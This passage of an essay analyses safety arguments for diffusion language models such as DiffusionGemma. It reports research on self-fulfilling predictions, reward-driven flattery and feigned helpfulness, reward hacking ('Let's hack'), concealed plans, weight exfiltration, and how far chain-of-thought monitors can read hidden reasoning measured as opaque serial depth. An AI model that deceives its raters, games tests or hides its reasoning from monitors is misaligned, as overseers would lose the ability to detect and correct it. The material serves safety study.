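A model could still steer even if it was never rewarded for steering. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model can't learn from historical data either to exploit its influence or to ignore it, because its predictions never affected the events in that data. What the model does once people start acting on its predictions therefore depends on how it generalises.

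Their example is a model that forecasts share prices for investors who trade on its forecasts. If it predicts a fall, investors sell and the price falls. Suppose a published forecast of a 50% chance of a fall leaves investors undecided, and the price falls half the time. A forecast of 95% causes a panic, and the price falls 95% of the time. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the average loss is 0.69 for the 50% forecast and 0.20 for the 95% forecast. A model that chose the forecast with the lowest expected loss would therefore choose 95% and cause the panic.

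Value myopia gives no protection here, because the model gains on the prediction it is currently making. The method of generation also matters little, since the forecast could be a single token. Writing a long text creates extra opportunities, though. When software feeds a model's output back to it, a model with agent-like tendencies might choose early outputs that make later ones easier to predict. Hubinger and colleagues single out this situation as one that makes the problem worse. This feedback occurs at every token in a left-to-right model and at every canvas in a diffusion model.

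A diffusion model like DiffusionGemma revises its predictions until they stop changing, a procedure that searches for text that is consistent with itself. A self-fulfilling forecast has to be consistent with how people will react to it, and the denoising procedure doesn't test that. The repeated revision is therefore not a reason to think diffusion is especially prone to self-fulfilling predictions.

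Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies. One is to have people commit to ignoring a prediction whenever a random number generator produces a certain result, and then ask the model what would happen in that case. They are generally pessimistic about this, partly because other AI systems might still react to what they expect the model to predict. Another remedy is to ask only about the past. They conclude that the model would probably have to predict worlds containing no powerful AI. None of these remedies depends on the order in which the model writes.

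The growing share of internet text written by language models also weakens the "fixed text" assumption. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that consequence-blindness partly breaks down when a model learns from such text, though how this affects the model is unclear. Within one training run, the targets are still fixed, so skewing its predictions doesn't lower the model's loss. The incentive changes if someone selects the text by results. Suppose a developer has a model attempt a task 100 times, keeps the ten attempts that succeed and trains on those. The training uses the ordinary next-token loss, but the model learns to write whatever leads to success. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as essentially the same as reinforcement learning.

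### Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text that the training procedure scores. For a left-to-right model, the basic form of the training signal is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(x) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \right]$$

where π_θ is the model and R(x) is the reward for the finished output. The reward multiplies every term in the sum. If an unusual first step leads to a good result, training makes that step more likely, even though it was a poor guess at how the text would continue. A reward for easily predictable text would soon teach the model in the fruit example to write only "a pear".

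None of this depends on writing from left to right. For a diffusion model, the sum can run over denoising steps instead of tokens, and the reward for the final text then reinforces the early steps that led to it. DiffusionGemma's second training stage included reinforcement learning, so its training already went beyond restoring fixed text. Exact speculative decoding doesn't change what a model writes, so it can't change which outputs earn a reward.

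So it was already wrong to assume that left-to-right models trained this way are blind to consequences. How far ahead they take consequences into account probably depends far more on the length of training episodes than on whether they write one token or 256 at a time. If each episode ends when the model submits an answer, nothing directly rewards the model for what happens a week later. Episodes in which an agent works through hundreds of tool calls reward much longer plans.

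Hubinger and colleagues leave open the possibility that reinforcement learning produces only a more specialised predictor. Developers often penalise a model for drifting far from its pre-trained version π_0. The paper cites a proof that the ideal result is the pre-trained model updated on the reward, as if the reward were evidence:

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. On this view, reinforcement learning selects a kind of text the model could already predict. Hubinger and colleagues call this the reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) conditioning hypothesis and find it plausible but uncertain.

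They describe two ways it could be false. Training might start with a model that predicts a helpful person, then remove everything except that person's ability to pursue aims and use that ability to run the model directly. Or specifying the right kind of helpful character might take so much information that training would more easily find a simple goal combined with the ability to work out what the raters want.

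Even if the hypothesis is true, it provides only limited reassurance. Suppose 1% of a pre-trained model's answers flatter the rater, and these earn a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. With β at 0.2, the formula raises the share of flattering answers to 60%. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that a reward for helpfulness fits both a helpful AI and one that is pretending to be helpful. A model that predicts the second would be simulating a character with a concealed plan, which the argument at the start of this section was supposed to rule out.

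Their analysis dates from January 2023 and focuses on human ratings, so it is a poor guide to the results of training on long agent tasks. But the difference in incentives it describes doesn't depend on task length.

### Does deception need a long view?

Hubinger and colleagues also apply myopia to deception, arguing that a model has a reason to deceive its developers now only if it cares about something it can get later. Pre-training doesn't directly reward caring about the future, so to become deceptive, a model would also have to develop that concern, which training doesn't particularly favor.

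Hubinger and colleagues put more weight on simplicity. "Satisfy human preferences" is a complicated goal, and training might more easily produce a model that has some simple goal of its own and merely acts as if it shared ours. "Predict this text" is already a simple goal for a model that understands the world well, so a deceptive model has less of an advantage. But the model also needs some notion of where its text comes from and how to apply that notion in unfamiliar situations, so they suggest keeping the collection of training data as simple as possible.

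Neither point relies on the token-by-token obstacle. "Predict the next four tokens" and "restore the damaged text" are about as simple as "predict the next token", and none of them rewards a model for what happens after training. So for models trained only on fixed text, the argument is as convincing as it was before. The new methods could still weaken it indirectly. A model that predicts people well already contains machinery for long-term planning, and Hubinger and colleagues worry that further training, especially reinforcement learning, could redirect that machinery toward the model's own goals. If multi-token prediction or diffusion improves the machinery, the model could pursue those goals more capably.

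### Being able to plan and having a goal

A language model can plan without having a goal of its own, just as a satnav can plan a route without wanting to go anywhere. It can also have a goal without a workable plan for reaching it. Much of the disagreement about the obstacle comes from treating evidence of planning as evidence of a goal.

A model that predicts chess games looks ahead for White on one move and for Black on the next. It can't be trying to win for both, so its lookahead doesn't show that the model has a goal of its own. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes the same distinction about power. A model that predicts how ambitious people behave will write power-seeking actions, but the actions are meant to gain power for the character, not for the model.

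Whether a goal belongs to the simulated character or is in the model's weights matters less once software carries out the character's decisions. If an agent program runs every command in the text, a simulated embezzler can move real money. The distinction still affects how developers should respond, because a different prompt may remove a character's goal, while a goal in the weights may return under any prompt, possibly in a character that hides it.

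Tests of planning usually state the goal in the prompt, such as the last node of a path, a target number or a customer's request, so they can't show which of these applies. A diffusion model that solved every such problem would show only that it can reach goals other people set. To find out whether it has a goal of its own, researchers would need to vary the characters and the tasks and check whether the model keeps favouring the same outcome when nothing in the prompt asks for it.

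## Can people still read the reasoning of a diffusion model?

One safety argument does depend on how a model writes, and it favours token-by-token writing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that people can oversee today's models partly because the models have to write down their longer reasoning. Developers can have a second model, a monitor, read this chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour.

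The argument rests on the fact that, within a forward pass, information in a transformer moves up from layer to layer, and attention carries it to later positions. It can get from the top layers back to the bottom only as a token. If each layer of a 60-layer model could do one step of a calculation, 600 successive steps would take ten forward passes, and the model would have to put its intermediate results into tokens at least nine times.

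Korbak and colleagues expect that the most serious misbehaviour, such as sabotage or a model secretly copying its weights to another computer, would usually take planning, and that the model would have to do some of that planning in writing. Their argument differs from the token-by-token obstacle because they don't claim that a left-to-right model can't plan. Evidence that models look ahead by a phrase or a line is consistent with their view, since a model can plan that far within a single forward pass.

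Korbak and colleagues describe several limits to this argument. It covers only tasks too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, and some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, but training could remove that habit. Even on a hard task, a model might write down the innocent part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part in its activations. Some harmful actions may also need little reasoning. A new architecture could let a model reason at length without writing anything.

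### Measuring hidden computation

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this argument quantitative using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through a state that people can read.

To calculate it, they break the model into simple operations on at most two numbers each, and count the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs, then one. Adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

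Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four inputs by weights (1), adds the results (2) and applies the function (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds the results (2), for a depth of 3.

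The total is 9. For a transformer with L layers, activations of D numbers and a text of T tokens, the depth between one token and the next grows in proportion to

$$L\,(\log T + \log D)$$

The length of the text has little effect on the depth. For Gemma 3 27B, an earlier left-to-right model from Google, doubling the length adds 20 to a depth of more than 11,000. But passing unreadable vectors instead of tokens from one reasoning step to the next would multiply the depth by the number of steps.

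Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within one forward pass. They cite a result from complexity theory about choosing a series of actions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve this problem in general, although an ordinary step-by-step program can solve it efficiently.

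### How deep is DiffusionGemma?

People can read the tokens that DiffusionGemma passes from one denoising step to the next. The model also passes self-conditioning vectors, and if people can't read those, the hidden chain of computation runs through every denoising step of a canvas. The chain ends when the canvas is finished, because only the finished text passes to the next canvas.

Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the depth for a context of 256,000 tokens:

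| Model | Opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between steps are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The largest figure is a worst case in which the model uses all 48 permitted steps. The two figures for DiffusionGemma are 47 steps apart, so each step adds about 12,435 to the depth. The model normally takes 12 to 16 steps, which would give a depth of about 160,000 to 210,000, or roughly 8 to 10 times that of Gemma 4.

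These ratios are rough. The software that calculated the bounds gives Gemma 4 26B A4B a greater depth than the larger Gemma 4 31B, which has a depth of 13,750, because it counts a sorting operation that the smaller model uses only for efficiency. The formulas that Engels and colleagues derived by hand imply that the ratio should be close to the number of denoising steps, so 28.6 may be too low for a run of 48 steps. The answer depends far more on whether people can read the vectors than on the details of the calculation.

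### What passes between denoising steps

In principle, the weighted average in a self-conditioning vector could mix small amounts of thousands of tokens in a pattern nobody could interpret. Engels and colleagues tested whether the model needs such patterns. At each position, they kept the probabilities of only the most probable tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary.

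DiffusionGemma did as well as before on programming, mathematics and science benchmarks when restricted to the top eight tokens at each position, or to tokens with a probability above 3%, of which there can be at most 33. Both tests kept the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens, so they don't rule out that the model uses those probabilities to pass on information.

Stricter limits lowered the scores. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, a follow-up on the Alignment Forum, attributes much of that loss to the sampler. With fewer tokens in its vectors, the model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer. When the follow-up used a gentler sampler, with up to 96 steps, higher temperatures and an entropy budget of 0.02 instead of 0.1, keeping only the most probable token preserved most of the accuracy. The extra steps may have let the model pass more information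 through the canvas instead of the vectors, but people can read the canvas.

A short list of tokens is useful to a reader only if the tokens make sense. To check whether they do, Engels and colleagues ran DiffusionGemma on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and compared the probable tokens at each step with the finished text. They counted a token as explained if it matched, or was close in meaning to, a final token at the same position or up to ten places away.

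More than 85% of the tokens with a probability above 3% were explained, even at the first denoising steps. Most of these were early guesses at the final text. The top eight tokens included many more unexplained ones, especially at late steps. By then the model often gives one token almost all the probability, so the other seven are probably noise, but Engels and colleagues couldn't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

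A token drawn at random would meet this criterion less than 0.5% of the time. The criterion accepts the final tokens at 21 positions and the 50 nearest neighbours of each, which is at most about 1,070 tokens out of 262,000. Common words such as "the" would pass by accident much more often. Some of the unexplained tokens may still be readable, as guesses at another way of phrasing the sentence.

### Can a monitor learn as much?

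Engels and colleagues also measured monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can learn relevant facts about a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. They used 12 sets of tests that Guan and colleagues published, and gave the monitor each model's reasoning and answer.

In most of the tests, the researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If this changes the model's behaviour, the monitor has to detect the influence from what the model wrote. Two other sets contain mathematics and physics problems that require particular theorems, and the monitor looks for evidence that the model used one. In the last set, the model has to answer questions about a chart without the image, which the researchers have removed, and the monitor looks for signs that the model is lying about having completed the task.

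The researchers could compare the two models on only six of the 12 sets. On five of the others, at least one model barely responded to the change in the prompt, and on the chart questions DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. On the remaining six, they found DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 similarly monitorable. DiffusionGemma's reasoning was shorter on every set, which makes the result a little stronger, because longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor.

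The result doesn't isolate how diffusion affects readability, because DiffusionGemma's reasoning in these tests ran over many canvases, and from one canvas to the next it works like a left-to-right model. Nobody has yet tested its monitorability on reasoning that fits within a single canvas, where diffusion could hide the most reasoning. The six comparisons also mostly concern hints and theorems, so they provide little evidence about whether a monitor would catch a model hiding a harmful plan.

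### Reading the states isn't the same as following the reasoning

Engels and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transparency. **Variable transparency** means people can understand snapshots of the model's state. **Algorithmic transparency** means they can use the snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its answer. A left-to-right chain of thought often provides both, because it resembles the way people explain their reasoning, in order. On a diffusion model's canvas, any token can influence any other, and the finished text doesn't show which tokens came first. Their case studies show several ways this makes the reasoning harder to follow.

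**Non-chronological reasoning** means working out later parts of the text before earlier ones. Engels and colleagues saw a correction like the one in the earlier arithmetic example when they asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800. By the fourth step, the model's leading answer was 9. Within three more steps, it had filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8. The squares run from 21² to 28², and 9 would be right if 400 itself counted. Someone who read only the final text would see an answer followed by an explanation, with no sign that the explanation had changed the answer.

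The model also estimates how long its answer will be before it has chosen the words. When Engels and colleagues asked for two sentences on photosynthesis, it was almost certain after one step that everything beyond position 55 would be empty, and the answer came to 50 tokens. If p_i is the probability that position i is empty, the expected length is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length}] = \sum_i (1 - p_i)$$

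When the researchers varied the number of sentences requested, this estimate was already close to the answer's final length after one step and matched it almost perfectly by the third. This is lookahead across the whole answer, but only about its length.

**Token smearing** happens when the model can predict that a word will appear but not where. While writing a function to check for balanced brackets, the model gave the word "bracket" some probability at many neighbouring positions in the function's description before concentrating it on a few. Smearing doesn't happen when each item depends on the one before, as in a chain of calculations, because the model can't predict far ahead.

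**Sequence smearing** is the same effect across whole passages. In the question about squares, both a one-digit and a two-digit answer were still possible at an early step. A second digit would shift all the following text by one position, so the canvas held a mixture of both versions of the passage. A reader would have to separate them to see the alternatives. Engels and colleagues saw this only when the versions differed in spacing, and found no convincing case in which the model held two passages with different meanings.

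*Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* describes what looks like such a case. Asked for a palindrome made of whole words, DiffusionGemma first favoured "All leaves fall when leaves fall all". Meanwhile, the probability of "All for one and one for all" rose from almost zero until it replaced the first phrase. The researchers could prevent this by removing the second phrase from the model's predictions partway through, so the model was using an alternative that its leading guesses didn't yet show.

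The follow-up also found that the model can calculate with such runners-up. The researchers asked for any letter and then the letter three places later, and the model chose G and J. When they raised the probability of H while keeping G the most likely, the second letter changed from J to K at the next step. This worked for several letters at once, but they found no significant effect for multiplication. In both cases the vectors were still readable as mixtures of tokens.

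**Intermediate-context reasoning** poses the clearest problem for a monitor that reads only finished text. Engels and colleagues had DiffusionGemma continue a series in which each number depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. After 5 and 8, for example, it would have to write "1Gold", even though it needs 13 to calculate the next number, 21. The model sometimes succeeded by writing the 3, using it to work out the later numbers, and then replacing it, so the finished text was missing a digit that the reasoning depended on.

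The model can settle on its answer and its explanation in either order, so the explanation may be a justification added afterwards. The follow-up tested this by replacing parts of the written reasoning with random tokens. On easier problems, the answer tended to stay the same, and the model had often settled on it before finishing the reasoning. On problems where the replacement changed the answer, the model had usually finished the reasoning before settling on an answer. Left-to-right models can also justify an answer they have already reached, but a diffusion model's intermediate steps can show that the answer came first.

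The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* overstates the conclusion of Engels and colleagues when it cites their work as showing that the model keeps its algorithmic transparency. In a post about the same work, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* (2026), Engels and colleagues say they still consider DiffusionGemma less algorithmically transparent than comparable left-to-right models.

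### Should the states count as readable?

The difference between 1.1 and 28.6 depends on a judgement about what people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to make that judgement. Researchers can test whether they can use the state to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or they can ask whether training would lead the model to use the state as people use language. Engels and colleagues relied mainly on experiments with the finished model.

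Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, judge readability by how the model was trained instead, and reach the opposite conclusion. They count a state as readable only if pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable output there, and if developers haven't since added new kinds of output or changed the model to treat the output as another kind of data. DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning fails this test because an average of token vectors isn't a token, so they rate the model's opaque serial depth as high. They rate the depth of LLaDA and Dream as low because these models pass only tokens and masks between steps.

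Developers can apply Sheffield and colleagues' rule before they train a model, but the rule ignores how legible the text turns out to be. If reinforcement learning garbled a model's chain of thought, the depth would stay the same. The researchers suspect that token-only diffusion would also produce less legible reasoning than left-to-right writing, and they consider a stricter rule that would limit how many tokens a model may write per forward pass. A sentence at a time seems fine to them and 10,000 tokens seems concerning. A canvas of 256 tokens falls between the two.

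The experiments are better evidence than the rule for DiffusionGemma as released, because they show how the model uses its vectors. They are much weaker evidence about its successors. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that techniques for reading a model's internal states can fully replace a written chain of thought, and they expect these techniques to become less effective as models grow.

Engels and colleagues share some of this concern. They attribute the readable states partly to the way DiffusionGemma calculates its vectors, which keeps them close to the vectors of real tokens, and partly to its training. A large amount of reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes could make the states more opaque. DiffusionGemma's training already included some reinforcement learning and its states are still readable, but nobody knows whether they would stay readable with much more. Larger canvases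 would also let the model do more reasoning before committing to any text.

DiffusionGemma's origin in Gemma 4 probably helps as well. The follow-up found that probes for 56 concepts in Gemma 4's activations largely worked on DiffusionGemma too. A model trained for diffusion from the start might not have this advantage.

A monitor reading the intermediate states would also have much more to read. Taking just the top token at every position for 12 steps gives 3,072 tokens for each 256-token canvas. Restricting the vectors to one token would make them easier to read, but in the follow-up, doing so without losing much accuracy required a slower sampler, and speed is DiffusionGemma's main advantage.

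### Multi-token prediction and hidden depth

Multi-token prediction is much less of a problem, at least in its usual forms. If developers remove the extra heads after training, the model has the same opaque serial depth as an ordinary model with the same layers.

Drafting lengthens the hidden chain slightly. In DeepSeek's design, the extra modules pass vectors to one another, so each module adds about one layer to the chain. With one module in a 60-layer model, that's less than 2%. The main model receives the drafted text as tokens and computes its own vectors from them, so the chain doesn't keep growing from one draft to the next. If a design fed the drafter's vectors back into the main model, every round could extend the chain.

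Depth measures only how much a model could do without writing anything down, though. Multi-token training might still teach a model to do more of its planning within each forward pass, as it seems to on star graphs. The model would then write down less of its reasoning while its depth stayed the same. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has the same gap when developers train a model to combine several reasoning steps in one pass.

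A model that writes one token at a time can also hide its reasoning. A looped transformer runs its layers several times before each token, so ten loops make the computation ten times as deep. COCONUT, a method from Meta, feeds the model's final vector back in as its next input instead of a token, so 1,000 reasoning steps make the computation 1,000 times as deep. The visibility argument therefore depends on how much computation happens between readable states. A diffusion model that passes only tokens from one step to the next can do less computation between those states than a left-to-right model with loops.

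This may already matter for leading models. Sheffield and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra has a substantially less monitorable chain of thought than earlier OpenAI models. The cause is unclear, but they think greater depth may have contributed, and they mention reports that Astra uses a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.
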